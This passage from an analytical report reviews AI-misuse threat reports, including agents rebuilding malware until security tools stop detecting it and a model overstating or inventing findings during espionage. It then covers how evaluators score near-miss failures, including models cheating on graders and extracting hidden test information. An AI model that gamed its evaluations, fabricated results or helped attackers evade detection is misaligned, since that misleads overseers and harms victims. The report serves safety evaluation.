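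Most of the detailed cases come from four reports, three of them by Anthropic. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes misuse of Anthropic's Claude models up to August 2025, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers one operation by a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state. The fourth report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), is by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and covers a person or small group who broke into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026. The skill levels in the table are the investigators' judgements or follow from the backgrounds they describe.

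| Case | Apparent skill | Did they iterate? | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller (Anthropic, August 2025) | Low | Yes, over several stages | Relied on the model to troubleshoot |
| Fraudulent remote workers (Anthropic, August 2025) | Low | Yes, in daily work | Fixed enough to keep their jobs |
| Data extortionist (Anthropic, August 2025) | Unclear | Yes | Got alternatives from the model |
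| Device intruder (AWS, early 2026) | Low to medium | A little | Moved to easier targets |
| Chinese espionage group (Anthropic, November 2025) | High | Yes, with human review | Had to check the model's claims |
| Russian espionage group (Anthropic, September 2026) | High | Yes, automatically | Had agents rebuild the tools |
| Student hackers (Anthropic, September 2026) | Trained | Yes, automatically | Had agents edit and retest |
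| Lone hacktivist (Anthropic, September 2026) | Unclear | Yes | Debugged with the model |
| Thief seeking an unreleased model (Anthropic, September 2026) | Experienced | Yes, by many routes | Failed every time |
| Weapons group (Anthropic, September 2026) | Skilled with hardware | Yes | Asked the model for the cause; result unknown |

### Beginners who kept asking

The UK-based ransomware seller charged $400 to $1,200 for software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic judged that this person could not write or troubleshoot the difficult parts without Claude. The software began with basic functions and became more sophisticated as the seller kept prompting, and Anthropic's technical analysis found it capable. An evaluator who scored only the first version would have understated what this person could eventually build.

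The case is weaker evidence about repair. Anthropic describes stages in which the seller added features, but doesn't describe a particular fault that the seller noticed and fixed. Software this complex rarely works the first time, so the seller probably made many repairs, but the record doesn't show how many attempts they took. Anthropic also doesn't identify any victims or say whether buyers got the product to work.

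The remote workers, North Korean operatives who had taken programming jobs under false identities, left clearer evidence because other people judged their output. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write code or do routine debugging without Claude. About 80% of their use of the model was consistent with holding a job. That job included responding to colleagues' reviews of their code, so their employers were unknowingly giving them expert feedback, which someone building a weapon in secret would not have. Most of the work was also ordinary web development. The case shows that people with little apparent skill can keep repairing routine code, but it doesn't show that they can do the same with dangerous work.

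The North Korean workers may also have been more skilled than they seemed. Anthropic's examples of their prompts include very basic questions, such as how to use an email program. But North Korea used to train such workers for years, and a trained programmer with several jobs might hand over routine debugging just to save time.

The data extortionist targeted at least 17 organisations in a month. When security software detected the attacker's tools, Claude supplied alternatives, though Anthropic does not say how often they worked. Anthropic's simulated example of a session summary includes a request to repair tools and a list of abandoned targets. If the example reflects what happened, the attacker fixed some failures and abandoned other attempts.

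### Moving to an easier target

AWS could see this attacker's failures in unusual detail because the attacker, who broke into devices, left working notes on an unsecured server. Models from at least two companies had given the attacker technically accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled whenever a target differed from the plan. AWS concluded that the attacker could not debug failed attempts and moved on from well-defended targets.

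The attacker looks like a novice, but the failures that AWS lists are weak evidence of a repair rate close to zero, because most were not near misses. The targets had already fixed the relevant flaw, had closed the connection the attacker needed, or ran a version that never had the flaw. An expert might have found another way in, but no small correction would have made the original attempt work.

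Moving on can also be the best choice for a skilled attacker. Suppose each hour spent on a hard target has a 2% chance of success and each hour spent on new targets has a 10% chance. After ten hours, an attacker who persists has an 18% chance of at least one success, and one who moves on has a 65% chance. Someone who wants money from any victim has little reason to repair a failed attack, so giving up is weak evidence that they couldn't have repaired it. AWS had other evidence of low skill, including tools that broke in unusual conditions and showed little sign of refinement.

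The attacker asked a model for help at least once, giving it a detailed description of a victim's network and requesting a plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not. AWS does not report the result. Despite these limitations, the attacker got deep into several organisations' networks. An evaluation against one well-defended target would have missed this harm, because the attacker could choose among thousands of poorly defended ones.

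An attacker with one specific goal cannot switch targets in this way. The thief in Anthropic's 2026 report wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. If 13 routes had each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would have worked about 95% of the time. So the chance per route was probably lower, or the routes shared an obstacle that trying another route could not remove. The same person had stolen data from other companies, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the failure.

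### Checking a model's false claims

The Chinese espionage group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says these errors meant every result had to be checked carefully, and considers them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

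Human operators reviewed Claude's work before the operation moved to a more serious stage. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. They could hardly have repeated the analysis in that time, so they probably relied on quick tests and their sense of what was plausible. Quick tests are often available in hacking, such as trying a stolen password, but a false claim about a laboratory procedure could take days to expose.

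Anthropic does not describe any case where the group caught and corrected a false claim, so the evidence that skilled users needed to check the model's output is stronger than the evidence about how well they checked it. It is also unclear what happened with most of the 30 targets. The group may have failed, given up, or run out of time when Anthropic banned its accounts.

### Loops that run without a person

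In several of the 2026 cases, the attackers had automated the repair loop, so their own patience mattered less. Anthropic reports that the Russian espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products detected its tools. When a tool was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Human operators stepped in mainly to improve the process. Anthropic gives no success rate for these repairs and says only that such a group could "in theory" adapt faster than defenders can respond.

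The student hackers had agents look for flaws in security equipment, write code to exploit them, and test and edit the code until it worked. One process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The agents ran the tests on the group's own copies of the products, which could be reset like the puzzles that Wei and colleagues used. Two of the operators were computing undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company. This training may have helped the group build a reliable test, after which the agents could do most of the repair.

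The lone hacktivist also used a private test setup, and developed and debugged an attack in a single session with Claude. The attack worked on at least four websites. Across the campaign, the hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations.

Some criminals in the 2026 report gave an agent a general goal and let it keep trying until it finished, often without understanding the victim's systems. An agent that works this way can do the debugging that the device intruder could not. This fits the earlier experiments in which agents made a user's programming skill less important, but Anthropic does not say how often such runs failed.

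Most attackers seem to use models for work they can test and fix in private. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network, where a mistake can end the attack.

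### Weapons and biology projects

Physical projects give slower feedback. The weapons group in Anthropic's 2026 report used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Each round of this repair loop can use up a rocket. Anthropic does not report whether the group found the fault and has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

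A Chinese user in the same report drafted a proposal for a naval defence system without physically testing anything. The user asked Claude to criticise each draft as a hostile expert would, then used the criticism to write the next one. This resembles the revisionist uplift that Amazon tried to measure, but the only reported feedback came from the model, so the changes may have made the proposal more persuasive without making the system more likely to work.

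Anthropic also describes five biology cases involving working scientists, and does not claim that they meant harm. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan studies, analyse data and prioritise experiments for a potentially dangerous virus project. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, partly because the researcher used only older, weaker models. In another case, a user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

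The length of a conversation is therefore a poor measure of uplift. An hour with a strong model may provide more uplift than thousands of messages to a weak one. Long use also doesn't prove that a model helped fix failed work. The first researcher asked for help interpreting data, which is part of diagnosing a failed experiment, but Anthropic does not describe any experiment that failed and then worked after the model's advice. These cases show that trained scientists return to a model throughout a project, but they provide no evidence about novices, who struggled to complete the laboratory work in the Active Site trial.

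### Is persistence a form of iteration?

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC warned that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

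Repeated attempts form a repair loop only if a failed attempt changes the next one. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the NCSC as describing automated attempts on many of an organisation's online services "in quick succession". That sounds more like the repeated independent attempts measured by pass@k. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and about 95% in 300, even if the agent learns nothing from its failures.

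Those figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely within one organisation. A company that keeps all its systems up to date may have no weak service to find, so 300 attempts could fail just as ten would. Repeated attempts therefore mainly endanger organisations that already have a weakness. Some of the attacks also gave intruders a foothold for further work by agents or people, which could include fixing failed attempts.

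Cheaper attempts are a form of uplift, even without repair or any new capability. If an agent lets someone make 30 times as many attempts for the same money, they may succeed where they would previously have run out of time.

### What the records leave out

Threat reports rarely give the number of people who tried and failed. Suppose 1,000 beginners try to build a harmful tool with a model and 20 succeed. If the model's developer publishes one success and no failures, readers learn that a beginner can succeed, but can't tell whether the success rate was 2% or 90%. People who give up after a few bad answers leave little to investigate. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, not typical. Bans cut some attempts short, so an unsuccessful attacker might have succeeded with another week.

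Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does. The device intruder used models from at least two companies, so one model could have fixed another's mistake without either company knowing. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. AWS learned so much because the intruder left files exposed, and investigators are less likely to get this view of more careful attackers.

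Investigators usually have to infer skill from prompts, code and mistakes, and AI-written code can make its user look more or less skilled than they are. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Investigators also risk circular reasoning if they treat heavy reliance on a model as a sign of low skill, because the people who rely on it most will then appear unskilled regardless of what they could do without it.

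For the same reason, the best available figures on skill should be read cautiously. Guru and colleagues scored each banned account for risk, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that skill only weakly predicts how much a model helps. But the rest of the score does not measure uplift, and a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded.

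The way Anthropic found the accounts could also have weakened the correlation. If an account attracts attention either because the user is clearly skilled or because the model gave alarming help, the unskilled users in the sample will mostly be those who got a lot of help. Skill could then seem unimportant among banned accounts even if skilled users generally got more help from the model.

Above all, these records have no control group. In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, but it has to estimate the harm without AI from its knowledge of earlier attacks. Some attackers would have had other options. The ransomware seller's customers, for example, could buy ransomware without writing it or using a model themselves.

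## How evaluators should score fixable failures

An attacker may be able to repair a fault that makes a model's output fail a test. Evaluators therefore have to decide how to treat an output that almost works. They can mark it as a failure, let someone try to repair it, or count it as a success on the assumption that a real user would have fixed it.

### Three policies

First-attempt scoring takes the least work and is the easiest policy to repeat. Two teams that run the same model on the same questions should get about the same score, because nobody has to decide how much help to give or when to stop. The score also doesn't depend on the evaluators' own skill. First-attempt scoring also fits cases where a real user gets only one attempt. In its system card for the full version of o1, OpenAI scored single attempts at fixing software because a real engineer does not know in advance which tests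 a change will have to pass. However, OpenAI let the model try again when its output was not a valid change to the code, so it still excused one kind of failure.

Scoring the whole repair loop comes closer to real use because it measures how well failures get fixed as well as how good the first draft was. But the result depends on how many rounds the evaluators allow and what feedback they give. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024 describes hacking tests in which the early versions o1-preview and o1-mini each had 12 attempts at each puzzle, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. An evaluator who allowed fewer attempts or rounds could have reported a lower score for the same model.

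Counting fixable failures as successes builds in a safety margin. Evaluators have days or weeks with a model, but its users will have months, and they will share methods and build better tools. If a fault looks easy to fix, it is prudent to assume someone will fix it. The harm from missing a danger may be impossible to undo, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing or safeguards.

However, this margin applies to what the model can do and doesn't always carry over to uplift. Suppose 100 people write plans with a model and 100 without it. With the model, 20 plans work and 30 are near misses. Without it, 10 work and 35 are near misses. People with the model can repair 60% of their near misses, and people without it only 20%.

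| Scoring policy | Successes with the model | Successes without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts only | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole repair loop | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| Near misses count as successes | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The supposedly cautious policy gives the smallest uplift because it credits the control group with repairs that most of its members could not make. If the evaluators counted near misses as successes only in the model group, the difference would be 40 points, nearly twice the true figure. Counting near misses as successes makes sense when testing a model working alone, but in a trial with a control group, only the repair loop shows which participants can fix which failures.

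### METR's rule for spurious failures

METR set out the clearest early rule in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. The guidelines, which cover tests of autonomous agents, are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without having to make all of that improvement first.

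Evaluators start by giving the model basic training and tools, including a command line. They run it on a set of practice tasks, find out why it fails and improve it. Then they run it on a separate set of test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer unchecked, with plenty of its budget left | Patch the fault and continue, fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
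| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and let any later failures stand |

Failures caused by bugs in the test always count as spurious. So do failures caused by gaps in general knowledge, such as today's date, that evaluators could fill by adding the same text to every prompt. Other failures come from a model's habits, such as giving up early or expecting a human to do part of the work. To count as spurious under METR's criteria, these should be failures that an attentive person could detect and correct if they can follow complex instructions but have no expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task. They should also recur, mostly in the same direction.

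If an agent could have run the household expenses program described at the start but submitted it untested, the failure is spurious, because a standing reminder to run the code would help on every task. But METR classes missing domain knowledge as a real failure, so a laboratory plan with the wrong component fails, even though a trained biologist might correct it in a minute.

Under METR's rule, evaluators therefore excuse roughly those failures that a careful novice could fix and count those that only an expert could fix. This is reasonable for an agent working alone but too strict for a model used by an expert. Evaluators applying the rule to misuse need to ask whether the kind of user they are worried about could detect and correct the failure.

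An agent that gets past a spurious failure may still fail later in the task, so counting the run as a success can overstate the agent's capability. If 60% of patched runs would go on to succeed, counting ten of them as successes adds four false successes on average. Patching the fault and continuing the run avoids this error but takes more work.

METR mainly guarded against evaluators who might hide a model's ability. Every failed run needs a written explanation that a third party can check against the record. Evaluators have discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but they may not use it to lower the total score. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR pays less attention to exaggeration, though it acknowledges in an overview of these resources that the method will overestimate a model's ability if evaluators wrongly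 label failures as spurious. The method can also underestimate ability, and it takes a lot of labour. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### When too many failures look fixable

Later in 2024, METR tested o1-preview and found so many fixable failures that it could not say how capable the model was. According to OpenAI, METR had access to an early version for two weeks and to o1-preview itself for less than one. With basic scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), o1-preview did worse than models already on the market, but it performed about as well as the best of them once the scaffolding was adapted to it.

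METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the new models could do. The models reasoned and planned well, small changes to the scaffolding had brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits.

A strict score would have placed o1-preview behind its competitors. Counting every fixable failure as a success would have placed it far ahead, even though nobody had made the fixes. Evaluators in this position should publish both scores. The choice of scoring rule hardly matters if the scores are close, but if they are far apart, the evaluation has not settled how capable the model is, and the developer should not treat the lower score as reassurance.

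A wide gap is a reason to do more testing before release. METR suggests something similar in an example protocol, where developers usually respond to a worrying score by pausing and developing more thorough tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR also warns that developers under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result they want.

Evaluators still have little time to test models before release. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, used five tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary.

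### METR's recent practice

METR still looks for spurious failures, but in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used them to check its main result without correcting it. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes. Staff then read many of the failed runs of an earlier version and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the agent did not have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

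METR called this procedure "highly biased" because staff had looked for faults only in failed runs. Some successful runs may have been undeserved, and checking only failures can only raise the score. In its card for the full o1 model, OpenAI describes staff inspecting runs that had passed an automatic grader and rejecting them as incomplete. Evaluators who correct failures should therefore audit a random sample of successes with the same care.

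Some successes are undeserved because the model cheated. METR used a model to screen 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating, confirmed by hand that 14 of the 27 suspicious runs were cheating, and scored those 14 as failures, which changed the time-horizon estimate by about an hour. The scoring decision made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating scored as failure, 71 hours with those runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating scored as success. METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

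Repair loops make this problem worse because each round gives an agent another chance to find a flaw in the grader. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Evaluators who allow many rounds have to separate repairs that fix the product from those that only satisfy the test.

Consistent scoring solves part of the problem. When METR removed the seven faulty tasks, the time horizons of the new model and the older GPT-5 both rose by 28%, so the comparison between them barely changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the same pattern in the human data. METR estimates how long a task takes from the people who completed it and leaves out those who failed. Accounting for the failures raised models' time horizons by 28–47% but changed the estimated rate of progress by less than 10%.

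Evaluators can therefore compare two models under almost any scoring policy, as long as they apply the same one to both. But a safety threshold is a fixed level, so a change of 28–47% could move a model from one side of it to the other.

### What frameworks and reporting standards specify

Vaccaro and colleagues quote three commitments from developers' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it would track whether models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats. Anthropic's commitment covered models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google's covered help with "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's wording specifies the user's skill, but none of the three gives a number of attempts or a period of time. It is therefore unclear whether a model that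 helps a novice succeed on the fortieth try would meet these thresholds.

The wording of a threshold can also leave the comparison group unclear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many thresholds refer to increasing human ability without stating whether that group already uses AI. As AI tools become common, a control group without them represents fewer real people.

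System cards usually contain more detail. OpenAI's 2024 card gives the number of attempts and tool rounds for its hacking tests. Anthropic's cards describe the training of the biologists in its trials and how many days they had. Anthropic's grading scale for expert exercises also separates plans with narrow gaps from plans with fundamental errors. None of these cards report how many rounds a person needed or which faults they fixed along the way.

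Existing reporting standards also require little of this. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological evaluations excludes uplift trials and focuses on tests of models, according to *Principles and Guidelines*. Under medical guidelines for trials of AI, researchers should record the software version and plan for updates, but the guidelines are designed for a product that changes little during the trial. Existing frameworks also provide no guidance on documenting what researchers told users to do, how independently the AI worked, or how users changed its output before accepting it. These records would let a reader reconstruct a repair loop.

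*Principles and Guidelines* tries to fill these gaps with 33 guidelines. Researchers should keep the same model version throughout a trial, check whether participants follow the rules on AI use, and define the population they are studying, including its experience with AI as well as with the subject. But in a trial as long as Active Site's, keeping the same version would mean that participants finish with a model that real users have already replaced.

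### Novices or experts

The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass harm if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 potential attackers, and its 200,000 people with biology doctorates would include 0.2 on average. If a model raised each novice's chance of success by one in 10,000, it would add 0.03 expected successes. It would have to raise each biologist's chance by 15 percentage points to have the same effect.

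No laboratory trial of a realistic size could detect a change of one in 10,000, so if that argument is right, a result of "no significant uplift" among novices could leave most of this risk unmeasured.

It also assumes that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups. Past attackers give some reason to doubt this. Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators blamed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 on a government biodefence researcher. These few cases can't establish a rate, but if dangerous intentions were 1,500 times as common among trained biologists as among novices, both groups would contain the same number of people with such intentions.

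One reason to test experts is that they can fix near misses that novices can't recognise, so the same model output is more useful to them. Another is that a model may become useful to experts first, because they know what to ask, can reject a bad answer and can carry out a good one. A developer that waits until novices succeed may therefore discover the danger long after experts have begun to benefit. OpenAI judged in 2024 that its o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because non-experts would still lack laboratory skills. It considered the risk limited because the experts already knew a great deal, but called the capability a possible "leading indicator" of later developments.

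Whether experts gain first depends on the task. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers working on their own projects, while some less experienced programmers in the Eiffel study solved more problems with a model than without one. When an agent does all the repair itself, as it did on the AI Security Institute's hardest network, novices and experts may start to benefit at the same time. Experts are more likely to gain first when the user has to catch the model's mistakes or do the physical work, as in most of biology but little of hacking.

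The debate tends to leave out people between novices and experts, such as someone with a biology degree and a year of laboratory work. They far outnumber people with doctorates, and they can do routine bench work but may get stuck on a single unfamiliar step. A model that could get them past that step might add more risk than one that helped novices or experts. A trial with the budget to test three skill levels should include them.

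Experts differ so much that they are hard to compare with one another. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves, which also means the study needs fewer people. Each expert does two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, and half of the experts start with the model. But an expert may learn something from the model in the first task and use it in the second, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

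### A trial that measures repair

A trial could measure repair directly by giving both groups the same chance to iterate on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking the resemblance by testing whether performance on the harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks. They propose that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks.

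At each skill level, the researchers would form three groups with the same total working time. One group would use the model throughout. The other two would write a first draft with only the internet, then revise it, one with the model and the other without. The group without the model is the control that Amazon's study lacked. Comparing it with the group that used the model throughout gives the total uplift. Comparing it with the group that got the model halfway gives the uplift from using the model only for revision, excluding the benefit of extra time.

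Some participants would produce a first draft that already works, and others would produce nothing worth repairing. The researchers could so add a short exercise in which everyone repairs the same faulty plans, some with one small fault and others with an approach that could never work. This would show whether a model helps people decide when to start again, which the classic debugging experiments could not test.

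Participants should get the same feedback as a real user, with the same delay. For example, they might see a program's error messages immediately but have to wait until the next day for a visible laboratory result. Evaluators should not point out failures that participants would not discover themselves, because the trial is partly measuring whether participants notice them. Graders can check every version without telling participants the results, which would also show how many people had a working version and then broke it.

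Staff will sometimes have to intervene, for safety or because equipment has failed. They should log the time and exact words of each intervention, and whether it revealed where a fault was. The researchers can then report the results twice, once as observed and once counting successes that followed a substantive hint as failures. In the Los Alamos pilot, such a log would have shown how much of the fault-finding the experts did.

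Evaluators also need to define a "round", because an agent may test and correct its own code 60 times before the user sees anything. The simplest solution is to count a round each time the user receives an outcome and changes something, and to record the agent's internal corrections and the hours worked separately. For each skill level, evaluators would then report how many users had succeeded, were still trying or had given up after each round. They should also report how many stopped with a broken output that they believed was finished.

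Raw counts matter most when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is the ratio of the two groups' performance. When the control group scores zero, that ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a wholly new ability. But if the control group's true success rate were 5%, a group of 20 would have no successes about 36% of the time by chance.

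Evaluators should set two stopping rules before the trial starts, one for participants and one for themselves. Participants should be free to stop when they think they have finished, but all should face the same limit on hours. METR's protocol lets evaluators repeat a test until they are 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, as long as they correct for having checked more than once. Without that correction, checking the data five times in a standard test raises the error rate from 5% to about 14%.

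The plan should also state the smallest uplift that the trial must be able to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example, and want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 5% of the control group succeed, that takes about 80 people in each group, close to the size of the Active Site trial. Detecting a doubling would take about 720 in each.

Sources disagree about how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5% significance level and are lenient about multiple comparisons, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* requires a level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would increase the sample from 80 people to about 120. That stricter level suits a claim that AI improves ordinary work, but for a safety decision it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since a trial that narrowly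 missed it would seem to show that the model is safe.

A non-significant result should not clear a model either. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an uplift of a size chosen in advance. By this standard, the Active Site trial counts against a fivefold increase on a typical task of its kind but does not exclude a doubling, since the credible interval for the pooled estimate ended at 2.62.

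### Cost, simulated users and screening

Three groups of 80 people at each of two skill levels come to 480 participants. At the Active Site trial's cost of about $12,400 per person, the full design would cost around $6 million, and recruiting experts would probably make it more expensive. Developers can't do this for every model they release.

Evaluators can save money by replacing the participants with simulated users, as Laban and colleagues did. A second model plays the novice, reads the first model's replies, reports what happened and asks for help. These users are cheap enough to run through thousands of repair loops, and they can all start with the same knowledge.

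It is hard to make a capable model imitate a novice's ignorance realistically. Many Active Site participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so a simulated novice that promptly described every relevant detail would get better answers than they did. A simulated novice also can't do physical lab work such as pipetting. Evaluators should first check whether simulated novices ask similar questions, make similar mistakes and give up at similar rates to the people in a completed trial. Until then, evaluators can use the simulations to compare two models, but not to estimate how often people would succeed.

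Evaluators can also combine the three scoring policies, so that they run the expensive trial with people only when cheaper tests suggest it is necessary. They would start with a first-attempt test of the model alone and sort its failures into fixable and unfixable, based on the skill of the most capable user they are worried about. If the model scores below the level of concern even with every fixable failure counted as a success, they can usually stop. Otherwise, they would run automated repair loops with realistic feedback. Only models that still look worrying would go on to the trial with people.

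In the first stage, evaluators should also give the model faulty plans and ask what is wrong with them. A model can be poor at writing plans but good at repairing them, and a screen that only asked for plans would miss such a model.

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and the screen sends three of them to trials that cost $6 million each. The developer then spends $18 million a year on trials instead of $60 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the screen rarely clears a dangerous model, and a screen that catches 90% of dangerous models still clears one in ten of them.

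Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal version, in which researchers use past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to measured uplift. They could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a limit. There are too few trials to do this yet. A formula with four benchmarks and a constant can fit any five trials almost perfectly and still predict the sixth badly. The relationship may also change when models begin to test their own work, because a benchmark of advice quality would then be a poor guide to how much of the repair a user has to do.

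For the same reason, evaluators should occasionally run the full trial on a model that the screen has cleared. If they test people only with models that look dangerous, they will learn how often the screen raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a dangerous model.
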